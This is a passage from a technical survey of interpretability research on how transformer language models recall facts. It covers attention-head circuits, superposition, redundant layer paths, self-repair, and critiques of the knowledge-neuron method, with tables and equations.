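| Relation heads | 2 | 0 | 2.5 | 36% |
| Mixed heads | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 63% |
| MLPs | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 33% |
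| Sum | 7 | 3.5 | 5 | 86% |

The subject heads alone would produce "Rome", and the relation heads or the MLPs alone would produce "Spain". The model outputs "Italy" because it is the only candidate that every source promotes. Pythia's rankings are consistent with this. Its next-ranked answers after "Italy" were "Albania", a wrong country, and "Rome", which is associated with the Colosseum but isn't a country.

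Additive recall makes ablation results harder to interpret. Removing the relation heads in the example lowers Italy's probability only to 77%, so they would seem dispensable even though they add as much to Italy's score as the subject heads do. A search that contrasts the Colosseum with a landmark in Spain would also miss them, because their output depends little on the landmark. Chughtai and colleagues make a similar criticism of the Mary-and-John circuit, which explains how the model selects between two names but not how it determines that the answer should be a name.

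This account can be partly reconciled with the three-step one, because Geva and colleagues checked the combined output of all the heads in a layer, which can rank "Apple" first even if no single head does. The two accounts still differ on the role of the relation, which in the additive account contributes directly to the answer as well as guiding the extraction.

Chughtai and colleagues did not measure how much each kind of component matters overall, and they call the boundaries they drew between kinds of head somewhat arbitrary. For instance, they classify a head as a subject head if it draws over ten times as much of the right answer's score from the subject as from the relation. Their prompts mostly concern common categories such as sports and countries, where contributions are easiest to see. They found the same kinds of head in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and a larger Pythia model, although preliminary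 results suggest that relation heads in larger models depend more on the subject.

They also offer a partial explanation of the reversal curse, the finding that a model trained on "A is B" often can't complete "B is" with "A". An attention head that reads A and writes B doesn't help the model get from B to A. They describe their evidence for this as indirect.

### Running a recall circuit on its own

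*Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) isolated circuits and tested whether they could recall facts by themselves, which neither of the studies above did. The experiments used GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large, and some used TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion weights. Yao, Zhang and colleagues found the circuits with ACDC, cutting an edge if zeroing its contribution lowered the log probability of the right answer by less than a threshold between 0.005 and 0.02. A search on GPT-2 medium took one to two days for each type of knowledge.

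The results for GPT-2 medium cover 14 relations, including grammar and social stereotypes as well as facts. Each circuit had between 92 and 573 edges. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top ten words, and they searched almost entirely with examples that the full model got right by this standard. They then tested the circuits on other examples of the same relation.

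| Relation | Edges | Circuit, search examples | Full model, test examples | Circuit, test examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's language | 329 | 100% | 16% | 75% |
| Person's native language | 92 | 76% | 50% | 76% |
| Landmark's country | 278 | 60% | 16% | 36% |
| Capital city | 451 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Colour inside a fruit | 433 | 20% | 93% | 13% |
| Gender associated with a job | 226 | 66% | 100% | 66% |
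| Average of all 14 | – | 73% | 44% | 47% |

On the examples used to find them, the circuits kept about three-quarters of the full model's performance. On the test examples, random circuits of the same size scored zero, while some of the circuits found by the search surprisingly did better than the full model. Yao and colleagues suggest that components outside the circuits add noise that hinders recall.

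Another possible explanation is that the circuit promotes common answers instead of recalling individual facts. According to the additive account, much of the machinery promotes a whole category of answers. A circuit that pushed the names of common languages into the top ten would be right about many countries without recalling anything about them, and would beat a full model whose top ten also included words such as "the". The top-ten measure can't distinguish this from recall. A short list of common answers would cover far fewer cases for capitals, and there the circuit got every search example right and every test example wrong. The full model also failed all the test examples, so this doesn't prove that the circuit was guessing, but it provides no evidence that the circuit works for new capitals.

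#### From "France" to "French"

In GPT-2 medium's circuit for "The official language of France is", a relation head in layer 14 attends to the relation and outputs words such as "language". A "mover head" in the same layer attends to "France", and its output already contains "French". Both heads send their output to the MLP in layer 17, after which "French" becomes the top-ranked word. Later heads raise its probability further.

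Disabling the mover head made "Italian", "English" and "Spanish" more likely, while disabling the relation head made "a" and "that" more likely. The additive account would predict this, since the model can still produce the right category of answer, a language, without the subject but not without the relation. However, the rank of the answer improved gradually from the early layers onwards, whereas the three-step account might suggest a jump when late heads extract the answer. TinyLlama showed a sharper jump.

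Few of the attention heads in these circuits are specific to a single fact. One head in layer 21, for example, appears in the circuits for a city's country, a person's birthplace and a country's language. A circuit that produces "French" may therefore consist mostly of components that the model uses for questions about countries in general.

#### Wrong answers and worked examples

Yao and colleagues used the circuits to investigate why models hallucinate, or confidently give false answers. GPT-2 completes "The official currency of Malaysia is called" with "Malaysian" instead of "Ringgit". Both words gain support in the earlier layers, but a mover head in layer 15 selects the wrong one, and later layers don't correct it. This suggests that a model can give a wrong answer even when it has the right one partly available. However, the explanation rests on individual cases, and the researchers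 call competition between circuits a hypothesis.

Giving a model worked examples in the prompt, known as in-context learning, adds new attention heads to the circuit. When the prompt includes "The comparative form of small is smaller", these heads attend mainly to that example. Disabling them cut the probability of correct comparatives from 62% to 33%, while disabling random heads cut it only to 58%. For people's occupations, disabling them cut the probability from 35% to 23%, while disabling random heads cut it to 32%. The improvement from examples therefore depends partly on heads that copy a pattern from the prompt, and needn't involve better access to stored facts.

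A model that answers a two-step question correctly may not have worked through both steps. GPT-2 and TinyLlama could answer some two-step questions, such as one about the currency of a person's home country. When researchers deleted the first step, so that the prompt in effect asked for the currency of the person, the models still gave the same answer. They may have been combining associations with the person and with currencies, without working out the country.

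### How recall circuits form during training

These studies examined models that had finished training. To watch recall circuits form, Ou, Yao and colleagues continued training four small models on invented facts (*How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, 2025). They wrote biographies of 50,000 people, giving each a birth date, city, university, field of study and employer. One-fifth were real celebrities with invented details, and the rest were fictional. Each person appeared between 1 and 27 times, most only a few times, and the text totalled about 10 million tokens.

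After each stage of training, the researchers searched for circuits for a person's city, field of study and employer using EAP-IG, which scores edges by averaging gradients between two prompts. They kept enough edges to retain over 70% of the model's performance. This took about 8,000 edges in GPT-2 small (a quarter of the total) and 20,000 in GPT-2 medium (about 9%). Yao and colleagues' largest circuit in GPT-2 medium had 573 edges, or 0.25% of the same total. The two studies used different facts, search methods and standards of success, so neither number can be treated as the general size of a recall circuit.

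#### Formation and optimisation

Ou and colleagues measured how concentrated a circuit's importance was using entropy. If $P(e)$ is an edge's share of the total importance, then

$$H = -\sum_e P(e) \log P(e).$$

Four equally important edges give $H = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$. If one edge has 97% of the importance and the others have 1% each, $H$ falls to about 0.17.

Entropy fell in all four models, quickly at first and then more slowly. The slowdown began after seven passes through the text in GPT-2 small, four in GPT-2 medium, and one in both TinyLlama and Phi-1.5, a 1.3-billion-weight model from Microsoft. The researchers call the period before the slowdown formation and the period after it optimisation. During formation in the GPT-2 models, mover heads emerged in the middle and deeper layers while relation heads became rarer. During optimisation, the edges changed less but the circuits continued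 to improve.

To check that the early changes mattered, Ou and colleagues took the layout of edges from one stage of training and tested it in GPT-2 small at all the other stages. By the end of training, layouts from after the turning point performed 54% better on average than layouts from before it. They conclude that models first develop the machinery for extracting facts, in the deeper layers, and later enrich their representations of subjects, in the lower layers. The evidence for the later enrichment is indirect. They infer it from performance rising while the layout stays stable, but improvements to the weights of the extracting heads could have the same effect.

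#### Familiar names and frequent facts

The models learned new facts about celebrities faster than facts about fictional people. This could be because they already represented the celebrities as distinct people and only had to attach new details.

Recall was better for people who appeared more often in the training text. This seemed to be because the weights represent those people better, not because the model uses a different circuit for them. When tested on frequently mentioned people, circuits found using rarely mentioned people worked about as well as circuits found using frequently mentioned ones. The latter did badly on rarely mentioned people. If the same edges recall both groups, a list of edges can describe how a model recalls employers without locating the link between any particular person and their employer.

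Training GPT-2 small on text about a further batch of invented people also changed over 60% of the circuit's edges. Mixing some of the old text into the new training data reduced forgetting.

### Circuits made of single neurons

The circuits described so far treat a whole MLP as one node. Researchers had mostly avoided smaller nodes because they expected neurons to be too numerous and too hard to interpret. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier comparisons wrongly used the entries of the vector that an MLP writes to the residual stream, which mix the outputs of many neurons. Using the neurons' activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

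They also changed the attribution method to RelP, which treats the model's non-linear steps as fixed multipliers for a given prompt. This lets it score every neuron in one backward pass, whereas their version of integrated gradients took ten. The final test used the original model, with the neurons outside the circuit set to their averages.

In Llama-3.1-8B, about 200 neurons reproduced nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb form in a subject–verb agreement task, and removing them eliminated nearly all of that preference. The task requires grammar rather than facts about the world, but the result refutes the general objection that any circuit made of neurons must be enormous.

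Another of their tasks, which does depend on stored facts, asks for the capital of the state that contains a given city. Given Dallas, the model has to get to Texas and then to Austin. Arora and colleagues report that small sets of neurons encode particular steps, such as the one from city to state, and that changing their activations changes the answer. This comes closest to joining the neuron and circuit views, because it identifies neurons and gives each set a role in a longer computation. But the units are sets of neurons for a step, not single neurons for a fact. RelP also holds the attention pattern fixed, so it can show that information passes from the city to the final token but not why a head attends to the city.

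In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained models on Python code, forcing most of the weights to zero throughout training to make the circuits simpler. The sparsest models kept about one in 1,000 weights, so each neuron had only a few connections. To find the circuit for each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers learned which nodes they could replace with average values while still reaching a target level of performance. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict code equally well.

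One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes double from single, and an attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and the second's to copy its type. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Another circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging over the brackets so far. Researchers predicted from this that long lists would dilute the average and cause errors, and long lists did cause errors, even in ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a new failure in this way is stronger evidence of understanding than a high faithfulness score.

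In these tasks, the prompt contains the information that decides the answer. The task closest to factual recall is about variable types, where the model must know that Python adds items to a set with ".add" and extends a string with "+=". A model could learn this rule from many examples, but it has to store the link between Beats Music and Apple separately from thousands of other links between companies and owners. Gao and colleagues doubt that sparse models like theirs, which are inefficient to train, will ever match the most capable models. They have preliminary results from using a sparse model to explain an ordinary one, but they haven't yet used their method to trace how a model recalls facts about the world.

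## The view that a fact is spread over many redundant routes

A model that stores thousands of separate links between subjects and objects has to fit them into a limited number of neurons. BERT-base has 36,864 neurons. Dai and colleagues' search returned an average of 4.13 neurons for each of 27,738 facts, or about 114,600 pairings of a neuron with a fact. If these pairings were spread evenly, each neuron would be paired with about three facts. Most of the neurons they found were in the top layers, so those neurons must be paired with more, and the 34 relations in the test cover only a fraction of the facts BERT stores.

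So BERT can't have a separate neuron for every fact, but each fact could still have its own combination of neurons, since there are about 77 quadrillion ways to choose four from 36,864. The third view goes further and holds that a fact is spread over many neurons in several layers, that each of these neurons is also used for many other facts, and that the model can reach the answer by more than one route.

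### Superposition

Superposition means storing more features than there are neurons. For example, four neurons, A to D, can store six facts if each fact uses a different pair of neurons. Each neuron then helps store three facts. When the subject of fact AB comes up, neurons A and B each reach an activation of 1. If a fact's score is the sum of its two neurons' activations, AB scores 2, the four facts that share one neuron with it score 1, and CD scores 0. The correct fact scores highest even though both of its neurons also help store other facts.

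The scheme fails if AB and CD are in use at the same time, because all six facts then score 2. It works only when few facts are in use at once, but a model rarely needs facts about two different people at the same token.

Ablation results are hard to interpret in such a system. Zeroing neuron A lowers AB's score to 1, the same as BC's and BD's, so the model can no longer pick the right fact. Zeroing A disrupts AC and AD in the same way, so a researcher who tested only AB would wrongly conclude that A is specific to that fact.

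Sharing neurons also makes better use of the weights. A neuron in BERT-base has 768 weights in its input vector and 768 in its output vector. Picking one answer out of 1,024 takes only 10 bits of information, so 1,536 weights are far more than one fact needs. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, worked out how many facts an MLP can hold if its neurons share the work. They set the weights by a formula instead of training them, and studied the margin by which the right answer beats its closest rival. For $F$ facts, $m$ neurons and evenly scattered vectors of length $d$, they show that

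$$\text{margin} \geq 1 - C\sqrt{\frac{F \log F}{md}},$$

where $C$ is a constant. The 1 comes from the fact itself, and the term after it is interference from all the others. The margin stays positive as long as $F \log F$ is small enough compared with $md$, which is proportional to the number of weights. The number of facts can therefore grow almost in step with the weights, which is the best rate that any design can achieve. According to Garcia and colleagues, models that assign facts to individual neurons do worse.

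This shows that an MLP can store facts in this way, but not that training leads to it. Garcia and colleagues do treat it as established that trained language models store facts at about the best possible rate, which would be hard to explain if each fact had its own neurons. But this also counts against redundancy, because a model under pressure to store as much as possible shouldn't keep several copies of one fact. The claim that facts are redundant therefore needs separate evidence from the claim that they are spread out.

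### An attempt to explain recall neuron by neuron

Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact Finding*, a series of posts from Google DeepMind, chose a task in which they expected heavy superposition and tried to explain it down to the neurons. They asked Pythia-2.8B which of three sports each of 1,500 athletes plays. (This is the source of the athlete circuit whose faithfulness scores depended so much on the type of ablation.)

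They managed to narrow down where the lookup happens. For a two-word name such as "Michael Jordan", and counting layers from 0, it works roughly like this:

1. Attention heads in layers 0 and 1 bring "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", where the stream then holds approximately the sum of two vectors, one for each word.
2. The MLPs in layers 2 to 6, which have about 50,000 neurons between them, turn this sum into a vector that represents the athlete's sport.
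3. Later attention heads, above all head 20 in layer 16, read the sport from that vector and write it at the end of the prompt.

When the Google DeepMind team replaced the last step with a linear read-out built from the weights of head 20, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%. When they also removed the rest of the prompt and all attention from layer 2 onwards, the five MLPs still gave the right sport for about 85% of athletes.

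How those MLPs find the sport was much harder to explain. The sum contains "Michael" and "Jordan", but usually neither word is enough to identify the sport. The model has to link Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan to basketball without also linking the name Michael Duncan to it, so some part of the model has to respond to the combination of two names. One neuron could do this by computing $\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{Michael} + \text{Jordan} - 1)$, where each word counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if it isn't. On the simplest account, many such neurons work in parallel, each responds to many athletes, and their outputs add up to the right facts.

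The Google DeepMind team tested three predictions of this account, and all of them failed:

- The MLPs should work independently of each other. But cutting the connections between them, especially those from layer 2, clearly damaged recall.
- The same neurons should matter for everything the model knows about an athlete. The team ablated neurons one at a time and measured the effect on nine facts about Michael Jordan. A neuron's effect on one fact barely predicted its effect on another.
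- The neurons that feed the read-out should detect the combination of names themselves. By the team's median estimate, they accounted for only about 23% of the response to the combination, so earlier neurons must have computed much of it.

Another hypothesis is that the early MLPs convert each name into an arbitrary code, so that names with a word in common no longer resemble each other, and the later MLPs look up the sport from that code. If so, the sport should not be readable from the residual stream until the lookup begins. But a linear classifier was right about 50% of the time on the summed name vectors alone, compared with 33% by chance, and its accuracy rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer. The MLPs do reduce the resemblance between names more than MLPs with random weights do, so a weaker version of the hypothesis may be right, but the team found it extremely hard to test.

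They did find one striking neuron, neuron 6045 in layer 5, which is more active for baseball players than for other athletes. Setting it to its mean raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, roughly equivalent to the probability of the right answer falling from 85% to 75%. Setting it to zero raised the loss to 0.559, equivalent to a probability of about 57%. So a single neuron can matter a good deal even in a computation that is mostly spread out. But this one responds to baseball players in general and doesn't store any particular player's sport. It also responded to "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External Links".

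### Why a lookup table may have no simpler description

The Google DeepMind team argue that we should expect this kind of failure when a task is pure memorisation. Knowing LeBron James's team doesn't help anyone work out Donovan Mitchell's. In a task with general rules, a network can compute useful intermediate results, such as the edges in a picture, and researchers can look for them. Without such rules, the only relevant intermediate things to represent are the individual cases. Each neuron then amounts to a list of how strongly it responds to each athlete, and the network's answer is the sum of many such lists.

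In this invented example, positive numbers favour basketball and negative ones favour baseball:

| | Michael Jordan | Tim Duncan | Babe Ruth | Aaron Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 3 | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Neuron 2 | −1 | 2 | −3 | 1 |
| Neuron 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Sum | 3 | 3 | −1 | −2 |
| Correct sport | Basketball | Basketball | Baseball | Baseball |

Each neuron alone gives the wrong answer for at least one athlete, but their sum gives the right answer for all four. No neuron's meaning can be stated more briefly than by listing its row of numbers. If an experimenter removed neuron 2, the model would get only Ruth wrong. The experimenter might then conclude that neuron 2 stores Ruth's sport, although it contributes to all four answers.

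The argument is persuasive for arbitrary facts, but few facts are completely arbitrary. The classifier's 50% accuracy on the name vectors shows that names carry some information about sports, and many real facts are more predictable than that. The search also used only 1,500 athletes to study 50,000 neurons, so many different explanations could fit the same data. Nanda and colleagues suspect that the mechanism may be fundamentally uninterpretable, but they don't claim to have ruled out a simpler account.

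### Features instead of neurons

If neurons share facts so heavily, the neuron may be the wrong unit. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite an activation vector as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a much longer list. In the example with neurons A to D, an ideal autoencoder would recover the six pairs as six features, one per fact.

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, compared neurons with autoencoder features in the 2- and 9-billion-weight versions of Google's Gemma-2. They used facts from PARAREL and autoencoders that Google had already trained. For each fact, they set the most active features to zero, rebuilt the activation from the remaining features and ran the model with it. For comparison, they zeroed knowledge neurons found by an attribution method. They also had another language model predict how active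 each unit would be, and scored interpretability by the correlation between predicted and real activity. The neuron figures below are calculated from the ratios they report.

| | Features of the stream after the MLP | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the answer's probability, all selected units removed | about 85% | about 45% |
| Fall in the answer's probability, one unit removed | about 60% | about 20% |
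| Average interpretability score | about 0.6 | about 0.15 |

The comparison in the first two rows favors the features. A neuron makes one contribution to the residual stream, while a feature of the stream can combine the outputs of many neurons and attention heads, so removing it naturally does more damage. It is fairer to compare neurons with features that the autoencoder finds in the MLP's own activations. Removing those features lowered the answer's probability by a little under 80%, still far more than removing neurons did.

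The researchers also tested whether the units respond only to the right facts. They chose features and neurons associated with five relations and varied the share of prompts about those relations from none to all. The features were inactive when there were no such prompts and became more active as the share rose, while the neurons were noticeably active even with none. This is good evidence that the features are more selective for relations, but it doesn't show that they distinguish between facts that share a relation. A feature for "holds the position of" would pass the test even if it responded the same way to every politician.

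Arora and colleagues, however, report that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoder features. They measured how few units a circuit needs, while Chen, Cao and colleagues measured how much each unit matters and how easy it is to describe, so the two results don't contradict each other. Together, they show that a fact can look scattered or concentrated depending on the units researchers use to measure it.

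### Routes through the layers

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, treated each whole layer as one step, so they did not have to choose units within a layer. They asked which layers must process the subject's name before the model can answer. They call a sufficient set of layers an attribute-computation path, and a path is minimal if the model fails to answer when any one of its layers is missing.

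In their example, the model completes "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German". They first use an operation called lock to find where the processing of her name can stop. Lock copies the vectors at "Angela Merkel" after a given layer into all the later layers, so that those layers can't develop them further. The path ends at the earliest layer where the model still answers "German" after this copying, which is layer 9 in the example.

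A second operation, isolate, tests which of the earlier layers are necessary. It uses activations from a prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. The first layer on a candidate path receives the initial vectors for "Angela Merkel", and each later layer on the path receives the output of the one before it. The skipped layers receive Gates's activations at the name's position. The model can still draw on the skipped layers when it processes later words in the prompt, but at that position they contain only information about Gates. If the model still answers "German", it didn't need those layers to process Merkel's name.

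The search for a path is greedy, meaning that it takes the longest possible jump each time:

1. Start from the initial vectors for the name and find the highest layer that can receive them directly without changing the answer. In the example, a jump into layer 5 produces "English", but a jump into layer 4 produces "German", so layer 4 joins the path.
2. Take the output of that layer and look for the next longest jump, which leads to layer 8.
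3. Continue until locking the output of the latest layer is enough to produce "German".

To look for an alternative path, the researchers ran the same search without requiring it to finish by layer 9. They tested 2,000 facts in each of two models, all with one-token answers that the model got right. Path lengths count the initial vectors as one step.

| | LLaMA 3.1 8B (32 layers) | Qwen3 8B (36 layers) |
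|---|---|---|
| Mean path length | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Mean final layer | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with an alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Mean length of alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Mean final layer of alternative path | 13.93 | 18.06 |
| Facts with a working hybrid path | 35.4% | 32.8% |

The path lengths are strong evidence that no single layer supplies the fact, but weaker evidence that the fact itself is distributed. A layer can be necessary because it joins "Angela" to "Merkel", or puts her vectors into a form that later layers can use, without storing anything about her language. The description "non-contiguous" also fits Qwen much better than LLaMA, where two-thirds of the paths run through the first few layers without skipping any.

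The end of the path alone isn't always enough to produce the correct answer. When Hochman and colleagues gave the later layers the finished vectors but replaced everything before them with Gates's activations, LLaMA answered correctly for only 55.5% of the facts and Qwen for 44%. In the other cases, the rest of the prompt also needed information from earlier stages of the path. This makes it difficult to name one point at which the model has retrieved the fact.

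The evidence for redundancy comes from the alternative and hybrid paths. A hybrid joins the early steps of a fact's first path to the later steps of its alternative. Hybrids worked for about a third of the facts, so different layers can sometimes do the same job. But the researchers count any path that isn't identical to the first as an alternative, so two paths for one fact may both depend on the same layer. The alternatives therefore show that the model can reach the answer by several routes, but not that it stores several copies of the fact.

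Where a path lies also depends partly on the test. In another experiment, the skipped layers received the latest output from the path instead of Gates's activations, and LLaMA's alternative paths ended at layer 17.73 on average instead of 13.93. Path lengths hardly changed, so the amount of processing a name needs seems to be a fairly stable property of the model.

Hochman and colleagues regard their count of paths as a lower bound, because a greedy search can miss many combinations. They also say it's unclear whether the model uses the deeper routes in an ordinary run, and that these could be useless remnants of training. They suggest that the need for several steps may explain why editing a fact often works best somewhere other than where researchers locate it.

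### Self-repair

In those experiments, the researchers forced the model onto another route. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that a model can also make up for damage on its own. They gave factual prompts to a 7-billion-weight model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family and measured each layer's importance in two ways. They first measured its direct effect, which is how much the layer's output adds to the score of the model's top answer. They also measured how far that score fell when they ablated the layer by replacing its output with activations from other prompts.

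Ablation might be expected to show the larger effect, since it removes the layer's own contribution and also deprives later layers of their usual input. For most prompts and layers it showed the smaller one. In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 caused those in layer 20 to promote the answer more strongly than before. Some later MLPs, which normally lower the score of the top answer, also lowered it less. An invented case shows how far this can distort the result:

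| Contribution to the answer's score | Normal run | Early attention layer ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Early attention layer | 3.0 | 0 |
| Later attention layer | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Later MLP | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| Total | 2.5 | 1.8 |

The early layer contributes 3.0, but ablating it causes a drop of only 0.7. An experimenter who relied on ablation would greatly underestimate its contribution. Dai and colleagues' attribution score has the same weakness, because it estimates the effect of an ablation.

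*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* extends the finding to single attention heads, several families of models and ordinary text, and reports that the repair is incomplete and varies greatly between prompts. Sometimes the later components overcorrect, and the answer ends up with more support than it had before the ablation. Because of this variation, scaling up every ablation result can't correct for the repair.

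Self-repair also doesn't require a second copy of the fact. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that neighbouring layers partly cancel each other even without any ablation. They measured the cosine similarity between what successive layers add to the stream, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated vectors and −1 for opposites. It was typically between −0.3 and −0.15 in five of seven model families, including Llama 3. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the effect.

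Patrawala and colleagues also found that a layer removes more when the layer before it has written more. Ablating the earlier layer therefore leaves the next one less to remove, so the output changes less than expected. That would look like a backup taking over, although the next layer is only cancelling less.

### What could still be local

Long paths and self-repair are compatible with the view that a few neurons express a fact. Hochman and colleagues copy the whole output of a layer at the subject's name, so their method can't show whether one neuron in that layer matters or thousands do. A path through five layers might depend on one or two neurons in each, and an entity cell could be one of them. This is more plausible because Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons for steps such as the one from a city to its state.

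But this reply gives up part of the original view, because the neurons would form a sequence across several layers and the fact would depend on the whole sequence. Disabling them might also fail to remove the answer, if the model can switch to another route. To test this, an experimenter could disable only the few most important neurons on a fact's usual path and check under many wordings whether the answer disappears. If it does, the fact depends on few neurons despite its long path. If the answer survives, the experimenter still has to establish whether another route took over or the rest of the usual path was enough.

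## Do the neurons found hold facts?

Even if disabling a few neurons removed an answer under every wording, those neurons might not store the fact. Zeroing a neuron could make "Dublin" less likely after "The capital of Ireland is" because its weights link Ireland's capital to Dublin, which would be storage. But the neuron might instead raise words that often appear near the words in the prompt, whatever the sentence says about them. Or it might direct processing in general, for instance by making words such as "the" more or less likely on nearly every prompt, and affect "Dublin" only as a by-product. These explanations predict different results:

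| | Storage | Co-occurrence | Routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts that lead to the neuron | One fact in many wordings | Any that contain the right neighbouring words | Nearly all |
| What else changes when the neuron is zeroed | Little | Other words that appear in the same company | Unrelated answers and ordinary text |
| Effect of zeroing on the right answer | Less likely | Less likely | Less or more likely |

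One neuron can have more than one of these functions. A neuron that stores several facts in superposition would also affect several answers, so side effects alone can't rule out storage.

### Neurons for grammatical number

Niu and colleagues ran the search for knowledge neurons on grammar to test whether it is specific to facts. They used BLiMP, a collection of paired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses". BERT had to supply the determiner ("this", "that", "these" or "those"). For each of 283 combinations of determiner and noun, they inserted the combination into 1,000 sentences, which took the place of paraphrases, and ran the search with Dai and colleagues' thresholds.

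The search found neuron 1094 in layer 9 (counting from 0) for every combination with "these" or "those" and for none with "this" or "that". It found neuron 2096 in layer 10 for 93% of the combinations with "this" and 75% of those with "that", though the paper's appendix gives 88% and 81%. It never found neuron 2096 for plurals.

The researchers narrowed the search for grammatical number to two neurons partly by hand. According to the same appendix, neuron 1835 in layer 11 came up for 92% of combinations with "this" and 90% with "that", more often than the neuron they chose. They excluded it because it also had a strong effect in 3% of combinations with "these". Neuron 2686 in layer 11 came up for 85% of combinations with "that" and none with "this", so it seems to respond to the word "that" rather than to grammatical number.

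#### Comparing grammar with facts

To compare how localised grammar and facts are, Niu and colleagues counted the neurons that passed the search's initial thresholds. They also measured how similar the attribution scores were from one prompt to the next. They scaled each prompt's list of scores to length 1, placed the $n$ lists side by side in a matrix and took its largest singular value $\sigma_1$:

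$$R_1^2 = \frac{\sigma_1^2 - 1}{n - 1}.$$

The result is 1 if all the lists point the same way ($\sigma_1^2 = n$) and 0 if they are all at right angles to each other ($\sigma_1^2 = 1$). For two prompts, it is the absolute value of the cosine similarity between their lists.

The table gives the lowest and highest average for any grammar test on determiners and for any PARAREL relation.

| Model | Neurons, grammar | Neurons, facts | Similarity, grammar | Similarity, facts |
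|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.9–9.8 | 0.2–29.0 | 0.55–0.67 | 0.21–0.87 |
| GPT-2 | 0.1–1.3 | 1.5–42.1 | 0.15–0.24 | 0.27–0.76 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3.4–4.9 | 0.04–18.1 | 0.24–0.48 | 0.16–0.80 |

In BERT, the grammar scores fall within the range for facts, and both kinds of neuron are mostly in the top layers. Niu and colleagues take this as a sign that the same mechanism may handle grammar and facts. But the range for facts is so wide that many other tasks would probably fall within it too. In GPT-2, the ranges don't overlap on either measure, so grammar was clearly less localised than facts. This may be because GPT-2 reads from left to right and so had to predict the noun, which varies by sentence, whereas the test that led to the two BERT neurons has only four possible answers.

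#### What suppression changed

Zeroing the plural neuron in BERT lowered the probability of plural determiners and raised that of most singular ones. The effect extended to words the researchers hadn't used in the search, such as "both", "several" and "every", so the neuron doesn't just detect "these" and "those".

It also made "scattered" significantly less likely. English grammar allows "scattered" with a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but writers use it more often with plurals. "Any", "all" and "unified" shifted similarly but less. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron reflects how often words occur together rather than a rule of grammar.

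The result is evidence against a strict rule, but it doesn't show whether co-occurrence or meaning explains the preference. A neuron that represented the idea of several things would also favour "scattered", because only several things can be scattered. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would need to test words that often accompany plurals for reasons unrelated to their meaning.

Suppressing the neurons rarely changed which determiner BERT preferred. In the main test, BERT preferred the correct determiner in 100% of sentences before suppression and 94.8% after. The share fell by 2.0 to 2.7 points in three variants of the test with irregular nouns, added adjectives or both.

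Niu and colleagues point to a similar weakness with facts, citing *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023). That study measured reliability, the share of edits after which the model gives the intended new answer. On the CounterFact dataset, edits to knowledge neurons had a reliability of 47.86% in T5-XL but only 1.66% in GPT-J. On another dataset, ZsRE, the figures were 22.51% and 11.34%. The 34.4% that Dai and colleagues reported for BERT falls within this range, so their case study was not unusually weak.

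### Does this mean that MLPs hold no knowledge?

Niu and colleagues conclude from these results and their tests of weight editing that MLPs store "token expression patterns" and not knowledge, but their experiments support only part of this conclusion.

If MLPs stored both grammar and facts, the search would find neurons for both. Dai and colleagues expected this, remarking that their method also applies to other types of knowledge. Later researchers have used the same kind of score for social bias and, in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (2026), for neurons that help or harm performance on a whole task. The success on grammar therefore shows that finding a neuron this way is not evidence that it holds a fact, though this doesn't count as evidence against MLPs storing facts.

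The low rate of changed answers is also ambiguous. A neuron could supply part of a stored fact even if removing it rarely changes the answer, because other neurons may supply the rest or later layers may compensate. The results do refute the claim that the whole fact is in the few neurons found.

A changed answer also wouldn't prove that a neuron stores a fact. Arora and colleagues found a neuron in layer 23 of Llama-3.1-8B that is active at "is" in questions about state capitals. They could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for instance from Austin to Texas, in a majority of their examples by scaling the neuron's activation between zero and twice its normal value. This is a stricter test than most knowledge neurons pass. But the neuron has this effect across many states, so it can't be what links Texas in particular to Austin. It seems to signal to later layers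 that the answer should be a capital.

The rest of the argument depends on what "knowledge" means. Niu and colleagues write that what the edits change "reflects none of the traditional tautologies" that philosophers have associated with knowledge since Aristotle. In their tests of weight editing, an edited fact must also hold in reverse and with synonyms, so a model edited to say that Canada's capital is Rome should also say that Rome is the capital of Canada. This is a reasonable standard for knowledge, but entire models often fail it because of the reversal curse. Failing it therefore doesn't distinguish MLPs from attention, or stored facts from other patterns. Petroni and colleagues use a looser definition that requires only a correct completion. By that definition, weights that reliably produced "Ottawa" for Canada's capital would count as storing knowledge, even if they held only a pattern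 of tokens.

### Routing neurons in the last layer of GPT-2

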